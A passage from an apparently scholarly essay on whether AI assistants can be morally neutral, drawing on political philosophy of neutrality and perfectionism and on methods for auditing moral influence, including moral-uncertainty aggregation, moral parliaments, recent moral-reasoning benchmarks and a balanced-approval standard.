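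Equal space is also a crude measure of equal treatment. An unfamiliar argument may need 100 words of background before a reader can follow it, and 300 words of strong reasons help a side more than 300 words of weak ones. An auditor could count arguments or ask supporters of each side whether the answer states their case well. But an auditor who measured help by how much it changed readers' views would be measuring effects. Patten acknowledges this problem and says that his definition needs a measure of inputs that doesn't reduce to outputs. He finds one for taxes and playing fields, where the state assigns rates and rights, but moral arguments have no comparable unit.

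### Why neutrality may be impossible

Some philosophers think the search for the right definition is hopeless because nobody can be neutral. Fisher and colleagues draw on their work to argue that AI systems cannot be politically neutral. The arguments differ in strength, and most would also apply to moral neutrality.

One argument is that there is no neutral midpoint. Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views, which lie between left and right, are themselves political positions. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, gives a related numerical argument. Suppose two people want −4 and 6 units of some good. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is five units from what each of them wants. But if a third person wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours her, and no other amount is equally far from what all three want. In a country of millions, a neutral amount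 almost certainly doesn't exist.

Iwasa adds that a state could approach neutrality by supplying an absurd amount, such as 1,000, which nobody wants. This works only if the distances between the supply and each person's wishes are compared as ratios. The three people would be 1,004, 994 and 999 units from their wishes, so the distances would differ by about 1 per cent. In absolute terms, the largest difference between any two distances would grow from 5 units to 10. Even in this simple example, what counts as more neutral depends on the measure.

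The midpoint argument is a serious problem for an assistant that gives its own verdict. If it tells everyone that a care home is acceptable after an honest attempt at home care, it takes a moderate position that people at both ends reject. An assistant that explains several positions does not need a midpoint, but it still has to choose which positions to include.

Refusing to answer may not make an assistant neutral, because silence can favour the stronger side. Iwasa discusses a case that Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children each ask their father for support in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Similarly, an assistant that won't discuss assisted dying gives an advantage to the campaign with the bigger advertising budget.

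However, Raz used the quarrel to show that neutrality and fairness are different. In his view, the father may well be neutral, but his neutrality is unfair to the younger child. The example therefore casts doubt on whether neutrality is always desirable, but does little to show that it is impossible.

Raz argued that whether a country counts as neutral depends on the baseline used, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to the others. His example was the war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country, but suppose it could have sold them a commodity that was useful to both and scarce in only one. If withholding the commodity hindered the country that lacked it, Uruguay could be neutral only by starting to supply that country. But in the ordinary sense of the word, a country stops being neutral if it starts supplying one side with militarily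 useful goods during a war.

Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, replied that whether Uruguay hindered the warring countries depends on what they could reasonably expect from it. Neither expected anything, so Uruguay hindered nobody by staying away. Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations can vary between people in identical circumstances. This objection seems right for assistants. Someone used to a chatbot that discusses everything may feel rebuffed by a refusal that a person used to a search engine may hardly notice.

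A different objection is that neutrality itself requires values that not everybody shares. Fisher and colleagues cite the liberal philosopher John Rawls's point that a neutral state still affirms tolerance and civility. Thomas Nagel made a related criticism of Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own talents, status or beliefs. Patten reports that Nagel thought the experiment presupposed "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good, on which the best thing for anyone is to pursue their own path unimpeded. A monk or a son who lives for his family may not share that conception.

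Koppelman (2015), in *Neutrality and the religion analogy*, argues that even the American tradition of religious freedom depends on the belief that religion is valuable and deserves legal protection. Some atheists would reject that belief.

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish whether an actor is neutral, because effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials may have several motives, and that some philosophers therefore apply the neutrality requirement to the reasons officials give in public. These stated reasons are easier to check but may not be the real ones.

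This argument is about whether neutrality can be proved, but a father can be neutral between his children even if he can't prove it. An audit doesn't need certainty either. It can use a randomised experiment to estimate effects within a margin of error, and a developer's written instructions to its model as evidence of the developer's aims.

The technical obstacles that Fisher and colleagues describe are more practical. The people and texts used to train a model have biases. Because language models produce their answers partly by chance, a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer. An auditor would therefore need to sample many answers to the same question.

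### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they quote Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". But Raz was a leading critic of liberal neutrality. Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate it, although a section title in Raz's book calls only "strict" political neutrality impossible.

The two readings may be compatible. Once an auditor has chosen a baseline, one system can be more neutral than another: moving people by two points is less influence than moving them by nine. But if several baselines are equally defensible, a change can make a system more neutral by one and less neutral by another. For example, lengthening the case for assisted dying brings the readers closer to a control group that read nothing, but it may take them further from a control group that had a balanced discussion.

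*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that such conflicts are tolerable and even useful. It compares neutrality with fairness in algorithms. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can exactly satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups it judges have identical base rates. But when researchers allowed small disparities and tested 18 real datasets, they found many models that were roughly fair by conflicting definitions.

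There seems to be no comparable result for moral neutrality. The assisted-dying example gives some reason for caution, because the conflict between equal space and equal effects was eight points, which a small tolerance would not remove. The conflict could be much smaller for audiences that know both sides about equally well, and an experiment could test this.

Dai and Xiao would keep all the conflicting measures because each reflects a view of neutrality that somebody holds. They would also define how much inconsistency is acceptable. Reporting several measures is good practice, but a buyer still won't know what to do when the results conflict. A developer can also advertise the result it likes best, unless the auditor decides in advance which measure the certificate will be based on.

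### Neutrality that rests on values

Patten has a different answer to Nagel. He accepts that neutrality rests on values that are not neutral, and sees no problem with this. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden, which is also neutral. Its motive is partial, but the country is still neutral between Denmark and Norway.

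Patten bases state neutrality on the value of fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning a fair chance for people to live by the conception of the good they actually hold. Suppose a council taxes everyone to build an expensive lacrosse stadium and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who don't care for lacrosse then have less money for their own pursuits because they are paying for someone else's. That is a reason for the council to be neutral, although stronger reasons can override it. Patten thinks this reason is especially weighty in matters of religion, morality, family and sexuality.

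*The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2009) offers a similarly modest defence. It concedes that neutrality is unsustainable as a very abstract principle, but holds that governments do better to leave some questions undecided, such as which religion is true. On this view, a developer could not rely on a general duty of neutrality and would need a reason to be neutral on each kind of question.

On Patten's account, neutrality exists for the sake of self-determination, so the state has no reason to extend it to outlooks that reject self-determination. He acknowledges this limit and argues that followers of such outlooks cannot consistently complain, because they would be demanding a fair opportunity for themselves while asking for policies that deny it to others.

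A religious community might believes that its elders should decide how everyone in the region lives and dies, including people who don't belong to it. If a member complains that the state denies him a fair chance to live by his own values, Patten can show that he is contradicting himself. But the member may instead say, without contradiction, that the state should follow his outlook because it is true, and that nobody, himself included, has a right to self-determination. Patten can still exclude this outlook, but only by relying on self-determination, the value that the member rejects. This doesn't refute Patten, who never claimed that his starting point was neutral, but it does mean that his defence cannot persuade everyone it affects.

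Now suppose the community's members obey the elders but leave outsiders alone. Patten's wording suggests that neutrality doesn't apply to their outlook, because the outlook rejects the value of self-determination. His argument doesn't support this exclusion, because the outlook takes no opportunities away from outsiders. Children born into the community are a harder case, since they may never have had a real choice.

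An assistant could be neutral towards more outlooks than a state can. If a state gave the elders the power they wanted, other people would lose the freedom to live differently. An assistant takes away nobody's freedom by explaining the elders' view of assisted dying as fully as a liberal view, but it would restrict someone's freedom if it helped the elders track down a member who had fled. An auditor might therefore accept one list of outlooks for explanation and a shorter list for practical help. Either way, a certificate should name the outlooks it excludes, because otherwise their followers will assume that "neutral" covers them.

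Patten's value is a fair chance for people to live by the views they hold, but an assistant may also change those views. If it persuades a woman to oppose assisted dying, she can live by her new view as freely as she lived by the old one. Patten does mention that as an outlook loses followers, its institutions weaken, and those who remain may find it harder to live by. But to explain what could be wrong with the persuasion itself, a defender of neutrality needs another value, such as an interest in forming one's own convictions.

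### The case against aiming at neutrality

Political perfectionists think neutrality is the wrong aim. They hold that the state may promote valuable ways of life and discourage worthless ones. Defenders of this view include Raz, George Sher and Steven Wall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most perfectionists accept that a state may sometimes use coercion to promote good lives. But gentler measures, such as subsidies for valuable pursuits, often work better.

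The encyclopedia also describes the perfectionhists' case against neutrality. Raz argued that good ways of life often need political support, and that much of what people cherish in their culture might not survive strict neutrality. He also denied that perfectionists must believe in a single best life, since there can be many good lives that no one person could combine. Wall thinks defenders of neutrality overrate agreement relative to other goods. Sher adds that every government shapes its citizens' preferences whether it means to or not, and concludes that doing so deliberately doesn't reduce their autonomy any further.

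Sher's point carries over easily to AI. If an assistant is going to influence people anyway, a perfectionist would prefer the influence to be good. If a man wants to stop visiting his frail mother because the visits bore him, an evenhanded assistant would give him the case for stopping and the case for continuing. A perfectionist one might tell him that close relationships are part of a good life and suggest ways to make the visits more enjoyable.

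Critics reply that deliberate influence can be insulting even when it does no harm. Jeremy Waldron objected that a state that tries to improve people by altering their options treats them as incapable of deciding on the merits. Sher's argument doesn't fully answer this, because the insult lies in the intention. Perfectionists respond that assuming people sometimes make mistakes is not insulting, and that a state makes the same assumption whenever it enforces a disputed view of justice. For an assistant, the method may matter as much as the intention. The man would have little reason to feel insulted if the assistant told him openly why the visits might matter, but more reason to object if it left out the case for stopping without telling him.

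Patten also objects to perfectionist policies on grounds of fairness. No such policy will convert everyone. Those who keep the discouraged way of life pay for the policy and gain nothing from it, and their way of life may become harder to follow as others abandon it. He grants that a small subsidy that saved opera from extinction might be justified, since it would cost each taxpayer very little and so be only slightly unfair.

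Raz had a deeper reason to think that discouraging bad options does little harm. In his view, autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, so people lose nothing of value when a worthless option disappears. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this too strong. That criticism seems fair for moral convictions, because someone who has considered and rejected a bad argument arguably holds her view more securely than someone who never heard it.

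Wall has proposed a compromise in which the state should be neutral between ideals that have followers in the society and that reason cannot rank as better or worse, but may favour those ideals over inferior ones. An assistant built on this principle would be neutral between two defensible views of filial duty and would openly reject the view that frail parents are rubbish to be cleared away. Many people would probably prefer such an assistant to a strictly neutral one. But somebody has to decide which views reason can rank, and people disagree about this almost as much as about filial duty.

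Perfectionism is found outside Western thought too. Confucian thinkers have long held that rulers should help people become virtuous. As Mang explains in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, Joseph Chan has tried to adapt this idea for modern societies whose citizens don't share a single moral doctrine. Under what Chan calls moderate perfectionism, officials may appeal only to particular judgements about the good life that most people can accept, not to a whole moral system. They may promote filial piety, for example, but must not argue that it deserves support because it is central to Confucianism.

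Mang, who is a moderate perfectionist himself, doubts that this works. Most people accept that deep personal relationships make a life better, but filial piety is more specific. Many people who believe in mutual respect and parental care don't believe in filial piety as Confucians understand it, and Mang thinks it is unclear why anyone should accept it without accepting Confucianism. Chan replies that people of different backgrounds could debate and revise Confucian values until others recognised their worth. Mang thinks it is too early to count on that.

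The same distinction applies to advice about care homes. An assistant could tell almost anyone that staying close to a parent is worth some sacrifice. If it told a son that he owes his mother reverence, it would be relying on a tradition he may not share.

Mang also rejects the evenhanded alternative, in which a state promotes Confucian, Christian, Islamic and other values in turn. He expects this to offend everyone, because conflicting doctrines can't all be true and the state would have no consistent principle. The objection would apply to an assistant that praised filial piety to one user and independence from one's parents to the next, but it applies less to one that explains doctrines without endorsing them.

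### When the actor is a company

Most of these arguments concern governments, but companies build most AI assistants. Fisher and colleagues say that the same abstract principles apply to private developers. Patten would probably be more hesitant, since he holds that governments have a general reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. A company with very many users doesn't fit neatly into either category.

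Some reasons for neutrality are weaker when the actor is a company. The complaint about the lacrosse stadium was that residents had to pay for it. Nobody has to subscribe to a chatbot, and a dissatisfied user can switch to another. The complaint applies again if a government uses taxes to buy the assistant for schools, or if the few assistants on the market all lean the same way.

Companies may also have a right to take sides, and Fisher and colleagues list companies' free-speech rights among the reasons why neutrality may be undesirable. A Catholic newspaper wrongs nobody by opposing assisted dying, and an openly Catholic chatbot might do no wrong either. If chatbots openly took different sides, the range of products available to users could be evenhanded even if no single product was neutral. A company that advertises its assistant as neutral has less freedom to take sides, because users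 rely on that promise.

Neutral intentions offer even less protection with companies than with states. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so a company that wanted only revenue might train its assistant to agree with everyone. It would not aim to promote any outlook or judge which was best, so it would satisfy Patten's definitions of neutrality of aim and of justification. Yet its assistant could make strict users stricter and lenient users more lenient. Patten's legislators also had neutral intentions when they established their church.

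Perfectionism is harder to defend for a company than for a government. Voters can remove a government that promotes a foolish idea of the good life, but users have no vote on how a developer trains its model. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted a society's moral environment to grow out of the free decisions of millions of people rather than be imposed by a political majority. A company isn't a political majority, but if one team's choices about a model reach hundreds of millions of users overnight, their effect on the moral environment doesn't come from millions of free decisions either.

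## Judging one influence by several moral theories

An auditor who finds that a system has changed people's moral views may want to know whether the change is for the worse. Because relying on any single moral theory would defeat the purpose of a neutrality audit, the auditor could assess the change by several theories and then look for a way to combine the verdicts.

Suppose a woman complains to an assistant that her manager has promoted his niece, who is bad at her job. She rates the promotion 8 on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). She then mentions that the manager promised his dying sister to look after the niece, and the assistant asks how much that promise matters. After the conversation, she rates the promotion 6. Participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* rated a similar promotion, but the other details are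 fictional.

Whether her change of mind is good is a separate question from whether the promotion was wrong. Someone could condemn the promotion and still be glad she is less angry about it.

### Four assessments of one change

A utilitarian would look at the consequences of her change of mind. She may work more happily with the niece, or she may keep quiet the next time a relative gets a job that a better candidate deserved. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), which models several moral theories, distinguishes between utilitarians who judge by the consequences an agent expects and those who judge by the actual consequences. If the developer had good reason to expect calmer offices, but users started hiring their relatives, the two groups would disagree about the assistant. A rule utilitarian would ask what would happen if people generally took a milder view of nepotism,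 which is a realistic question about a product with millions of users.

A Kantian would ask whether everyone could act on the manager's maxim, the principle behind his action. A manager who secretly promotes his family relies on other people's trust in a promotion system that he is undermining. If his maxim fails the test for this reason, the woman's first rating was right and her new one is a mistake, whatever its effects. But Kantians disagree about how to describe a maxim, and "I will keep my promise to my sister" is easier to defend than "I will break the firm's rules for my family". Some Kantians would care more about how the assistant treated the woman. If it asked an honest question and left the judgement to her, it respected her as a reasoner, even if she then reasoned badly.

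A virtue ethicist would want to know whether she has become more merciful or more indifferent to fairness, and a two-point change in one rating can't show which. An Aristotelian might worry about her, because Aristotle counted justice among the virtues. A Stoic might be pleased that she is less angry. A care ethicist, for whom morality begins with responding to people's needs, might be pleased that she has noticed what the niece needs.

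A Confucian sees the manager as an uncle and a brother too. In the *Mencius*, a student asks why the sage-king Shun gave land and a title to his brother, who had repeatedly tried to kill him. Mencius answers that a humane man wants his brother to be rich and honoured, and adds that officials governed the land on the brother's behalf. Modern scholars still argue about whether this was virtue or corruption. A Confucian who stresses family loyalty might welcome the woman's leniency, but one who stresses giving office to the worthy, which is also a Confucian ideal, might not. The use of officials in the story suggests a middle course, in which the manager supports his niece without putting her in charge of anyone.

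So the theories differ about what to assess as well as about the verdict. An auditor would need follow-up data from the workplace for the utilitarian, a record of the conversation for some Kantians, and evidence about the woman's habits and relationships for the others. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* also distinguishes local evaluation, which considers only the choice someone made, from global evaluation, which compares that choice with the alternatives. A utilitarian looking for the best outcome has to compare alternatives, whereas a Kantian can test a maxim on its own, so measuring influence against a baseline suits the utilitarian better.

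### Requiring that no theory finds harm

Under the most cautious rule, the auditor passes an influence only if it is harmless according to every theory on the auditor's list. An objection based on any of these theories prevents a pass, however obscure the theory is.

This rule gets harder to satisfy with each theory the auditor adds. If greater leniency about nepotism is a loss by one theory and greater strictness is a loss by another, only an assistant that leaves the woman at 8 can pass, so the rule permits no moral influence. But if the list is short and the theories are similar, an assistant could make people far more opposed to animal cruelty and still pass, because that change is a gain by every theory on the list. Passing would show that the influence was acceptable by those theories, but not that it was small or even-handed.

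### Reporting the verdicts separately

The auditor can also publish a separate score for each moral theory, such as +2 for utilitarianism, −1 for Kantian ethics and −3 for virtue ethics, where a positive score means a change for the better under that theory. This avoids having to decide how large a utilitarian gain must be to outweigh a Kantian objection.

Yaacov (2025) argues in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* that combining scores from different moral theories hides moral disagreement, and that further deliberation may reveal that the scorer misunderstood the situation. He proposes a system that would deliberate in ordinary language and weigh reasons from many moral perspectives. For example, the auditor may learn that a better-qualified colleague needed the promotion just as badly as the niece did. Reweighting the old scores would not help, because they were based on an incomplete understanding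 of the situation.

A profile that gives each theory a single number has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since the −1 is only one Kantian's opinion. The auditor could instead report a range for each theory, but a buyer who needs a yes or no would still have to combine the verdicts.

### Weighting theories by credence

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, ask what people should do when they know the relevant facts but are unsure which moral theory is correct. They start from credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. They also use choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. Their default advice is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

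expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory i × choiceworthiness of A by theory i)

An auditor could adapt this formula to score an influence. With credences of 0.5 in utilitarianism, 0.3 in Kantian ethics and 0.2 in virtue ethics, the profile above gives:

(0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × −1) + (0.2 × −3) = +0.1

This total is nearly zero, even though the woman's change of mind matters according to every theory. If the virtue-ethics score had been −3.5, the total would have been exactly zero, even though the objection would have been stronger. A zero total means only that the weighted gains and losses cancel, so it would stay zero if every score were 1,000 times larger.

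The auditor also has to decide whose credences to use. MacAskill and colleagues write about a person making her own decision, and leave open whether she should use the credences she has or those she ought to have. A company with millions of users has no obvious set of credences to use. It could survey the public, but then the audit would come close to measuring public approval.

### Comparing values between theories

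Suppose someone now rewrites the virtue ethicist's scores on a scale with units half as large, so that −3 becomes −6. The total becomes:

(0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × −1) + (0.2 × −6) = −0.5

The verdict has reversed, although the virtue ethicist still ranks every influence in the same order and would make the same trade-offs between them. Only the scale has changed, much as it does in a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a virtue ethicist and a utilitarian have no shared measure for converting between their scales. Philosophers call this lack of a shared measure the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

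MacAskill and colleagues show that comparing units of value across moral theories is a problem even when the theories are closely related. Utilitarians value an extra year of life equally whoever gets it, while prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who have had less. Suppose a drug would save someone's life and give them nine more years, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug adds √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale and 9 on the utilitarian scale. For a 64-year-old, it adds about 0.54 and 9. An auditor who equated the two theories on the value of saving a life would make one prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units for the 16-year-old and about 17 for the 64-year-old.

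A badly chosen unit can also give one theory so much weight that another hardly counts. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagined a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the formula recommends this policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916 per cent sure that the average is what matters.

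MacAskill and colleagues allow that moral theories can sometimes be compared. If two utilitarians differ only about whether animals count, it is natural to assume that they value a human life equally. An auditor could similarly compare two Kantians who disagree only about family promises, but this does little to relate a Kantian's scale to a virtue ethicist's.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend giving moral theories "equal say" when they share no common scale. Ted Lockhart had suggested treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to theories that sort acts into only two categories. In their example, someone has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. Lockhart's approach would forbid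 her to lie to a murderer to save her family, because the lie would count as heavily as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony.

Their alternative, variance voting, equalises the spread of each theory's scores over all the options. The auditor subtracts the theory's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose there are three assistants to compare:

| Effect on the woman | Utilitarian | Kantian | Virtue ethicist |
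|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More lenient | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter | −2 | +1 | +3 |

The standard deviations are 1.63, 0.82 and 2.45. After dividing by them, the lenient assistant scores +1.22, −1.22 and −1.22, and its weighted total is exactly zero. Doubling the virtue ethicist's scale no longer changes the result, because the standard deviation doubles too. But all three assistants now tie at zero, even though they leave the woman with different views of nepotism.

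The result also depends on which assistants the auditor compares. Suppose the auditor adds a fourth that scores −9 with the virtue ethicist and 0 with the others. The virtue ethicist's scores become much more spread out, so each of her points counts for less, and the lenient assistant is then about 0.15 ahead of the one with no effect. A developer could therefore improve its product's rank by adding a very bad competitor to the comparison. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that variance voting is very sensitive to how one divides up the options.

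### Bargaining in a moral parliament

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) replace the sum with a negotiation. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome and that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a small group could win such a lottery, so larger groups have a reason to offer it concessions.

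The paper's example is a woman named Kira who is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 per cent in one that also counts other vertebrates, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in a ban on eating pork. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Her parliament would probably choose lentil curry, which is the favourite of few delegates but is strongly opposed by none.

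In the promotion case, a parliament with the credences above would have 50 utilitarians, 30 Kantians and 20 virtue ethicists. A vote between the lenient assistant and the one with no effect would tie 50 to 50, so both sides would have reason to seek a compromise, perhaps an assistant that asks about both the manager's promise and the colleagues he passed over. That assistant might be better, but it could still change the woman's mind.

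The parliament doesn't require converting one theory's values into another's, because only credence determines how many delegates each theory has. Its main theoretical defect is that its choices can form a cycle. With three equally likely theories and three options, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. An auditor could then certify each of three assistants as better than one of the others, with none best overall. Settling all decisions in a single vote would avoid this, but Newberry and Ord concede that such a vote would be too complex to offer much practical guidance.

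The procedure is also vague. Bostrom (2009), who published an early sketch of the model, called it "a kind of metaphor". *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies bargaining theory to the model. In bargaining models, the outcome usually depends on what each side gets if the talks fail, so an auditor who used one would have to choose another baseline.

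### The regress objection

All these rules need a list of theories, and most also need scores, weights or a voting procedure. Critics can object that choosing any of these is a moral decision, so the auditor has only replaced one moral question with another. A person unsure which theory is correct may also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, then unsure how to resolve this further doubt, and so on without end.

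MacAskill and colleagues reply that although people can have doubts at any particular level, it doesn't follow that anyone has doubts at every level at once, which human minds probably couldn't manage. They add that every approach includes some unconditional instruction. Even the advice to handle moral uncertainty however one sees fit applies to people who disagree with it.

These replies show that a person can reasonably stop somewhere and act, but not that an auditor's stopping point is neutral, because other people may reject it. Yaacov, for example, holds that several conflicting positions can be morally acceptable in the same case. An auditor who gives each theory a probability of being the one correct theory has already rejected his view.

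A rule for combining views can itself be a complete moral theory. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to simulate a negotiation between everyone with a stake in a situation. The model must treat the outcome as the moral answer and ignore any other ideas of morality it has learned. In the office example, the bargainers would include the manager, the niece and the colleagues who lost out. They might agree on a bonus for everyone, and a Kantian could still think the promotion wrong.

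One reply to the regress is to look for what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. A utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist and a Confucian could probably all agree that the assistant should not invent facts about the niece. Such agreement is useful for a rule about honesty, but it doesn't settle whether the woman should finish at 6 or at 8.

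A broader consensus usually requires excluding someone. Yaacov proposes a universal "moral threshold" that would rule out unreasonable positions and leave room for cultural differences above it. He acknowledges that deontology may support refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, but he would still rule that position out, which would leave strict deontologists outside the consensus.

Another reply is to report only conclusions that hold under several lists, weights and rules. If an influence is bad by every theory, no choice of positive weights or units can make its total positive, so that verdict is robust. The verdict on the promotion is not robust, because the total was +0.1, −0.5 or zero depending on the scale, and enlarging the virtue ethicist's scores by just 17 per cent would turn the original +0.1 negative. Robustness tests are good at detecting such fragile results, but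 they will leave many disputed cases undecided.

The most practical reply is for an auditor to publish the theories, the people who scored them, the weights and the rule for combining the scores, along with the totals that other reasonable choices would have produced. These choices are still moral ones, but a Confucian reader can then see that the calculation for the promotion left Confucians out.

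### Traditions without a systematic theory

Adding a Confucian row to the calculation would not be easy, because many moral traditions consist largely of stories, rituals, laws and examples of admirable people. Confucians have drawn on the story of Shun and his brother in their arguments for more than two thousand years, but the story contains no formula, and reducing it to a number would leave out what they find worth discussing.

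Yaacov would let his system learn from religious traditions, cultural practices and professional codes as well as from philosophical theories. It would adopt a community's values only if they met the universal threshold, and then learn from local judgements how much weight to give each value. He leaves open whether those judgements should come from experts, ordinary people or both.

The choice of who speaks for a religious tradition could decide the verdict. Clergy, scholars and ordinary believers often disagree, and the people with authority to speak may not include women, the young or dissenters. An auditor could ask several groups within a tradition and publish their answers separately.

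A tradition's influence also depends on how finely the auditor divides it. Newberry and Ord describe someone who is 90 per cent sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and 10 per cent sure of egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. If she splits utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, each gets 9 per cent, and she would act as an egoist if she followed the single most likely theory. An auditor who treated Confucianism as one outlook but counted every Protestant denomination separately could distort a result in a similar way.

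### How recent models of pluralism choose their theories

Computer scientists have had to make these choices to build their systems. The recent ones assess cases or the text of models' reasoning, but don't measure changes in users' moral judgements.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025), which combines the moral judgements of several language models, uses the narrowest list of moral theories. Its human annotators rated behaviour from 1 to 6 by deontology and by utilitarianism only. The models' combined judgements broadly agreed with the annotators', but Asian and European annotators sometimes disagreed with each other.

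In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) divide consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics into five subtheories each. They chose the subtheories with an expert, guided by coverage in philosophy and computational practicality, and say they could have chosen another set. Confucian ethics and care ethics both appear under virtue ethics. The choice of categories would matter in an audit. If an auditor gave all 15 subtheories equal weight, four versions of utilitarianism would together make up 27 per cent of the total and Confucian ethics less than 7 per cent.

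Their system gives each case three scores that add up to 1, one for each school. A case might score 0.6 for consequentialism, 0.1 for virtue ethics and 0.3 for deontology. The scores measure which kind of reasoning the case resembles, so a high score for deontology doesn't mean that a deontologist would approve. Because they add up to 1, they also can't show how strong the moral considerations are.

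The labels came partly from another AI. The researchers collected 450 cases, 30 for each subtheory, and had a DeepSeek model write some when they couldn't find enough. DeepSeek V3 then assigned the scores for the three schools. The researchers checked its agreement with human annotators and treated its scores as the true values. The finished system identified the labelled subtheory 89 per cent of the time. That is a good result for a classifier, but it measures agreement with the labels, not whether they are right. The system had particular difficulty telling Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic cases apart.

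*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer list of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning, such as theories, values and strategies for handling conflict. The team that selected them includes the moral philosopher Peter Railton. A language model picks the grounds most relevant to a case and reasons from them in the user's language. Since the list includes approaches to moral uncertainty, the model can choose how to combine theories as well as which ones to use.

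Listing many moral grounds doesn't ensure that the model uses them. In one case, firefighters had cut down 25 trees and their chief thought they could keep the wood. The model had to decide whether punishing the chief was acceptable to someone who valued both public ethics and forgiveness. It selected ten grounds, explicitly mentioned two, and approved the punishment, although the correct label was "ambiguous". Extra training improved the average score on the team's own test by 3.7 points. But the labels in that test follow from descriptions of a character's values, so the scores mainly measure how well a model reasons from someone else's point of view.

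Lee and colleagues use language as a stand-in for culture. When the model chose contractarianism for a Korean version of one case, they interpret the choice as a reflection of Confucian values. Contractarianism derives morality from agreements that self-interested people would make, and its best-known source is Thomas Hobbes. Many Confucians would not expect it to represent their values.

*MoReBench* (2025) asked 53 experts, mostly trained moral philosophers, to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. More than 80 per cent of the experts were from the United States, Britain or Canada. A separate set of 150 examples tests reasoning under five Western moral theories. Leading models of 2025 scored about 65 per cent on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, 58 per cent on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 57 per cent on contractarianism. If an auditor used such a model to produce each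 theory's verdict, it would represent Kantianism and utilitarianism better than virtue ethics and contractarianism. *Position* adds that the benchmark doesn't represent how theories should apply to cases, so it can't easily distinguish a model that misunderstands a theory from one that misapplies it.

MoReBench also checked whether its criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. The difference was not significant, which the paper took as a sign that the criteria were unbiased, but 30 arguments in each set are too few to rule out a bias of half a standard deviation.

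## Standards drawn from approval and from deliberation

Two recent standards for AI systems rely on people's judgements instead of moral theories. The first asks people who disagree about an issue to rate the same answer, and the best answer is one that both sides approve of. The second compares a system's influence with the effect of ordinary citizens studying and discussing an issue. Both come from work on politics, so the results below concern approval of text or changes in political opinion, not moral judgement.

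### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed that when an AI system answers a controversial question, as many people as possible on each side should say the answer fairly includes their view, and both sides should say so at the same rate. He compares this to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which opponents in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately, even if they agree on nothing else. Stray, Yang and colleagues turned the proposal into a formula and tested it in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026).

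For a question x, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answer of maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

y* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose supporters and opponents of the death penalty rate three answers to the same question:

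| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |

Both sides approve of C equally, but both prefer B, so C is not on the frontier. A is on the frontier because supporters like it best, but its approval gap is large. The auditor therefore chooses B. Without the frontier requirement, the auditor would have to choose C, or even an answer that both sides hated equally.

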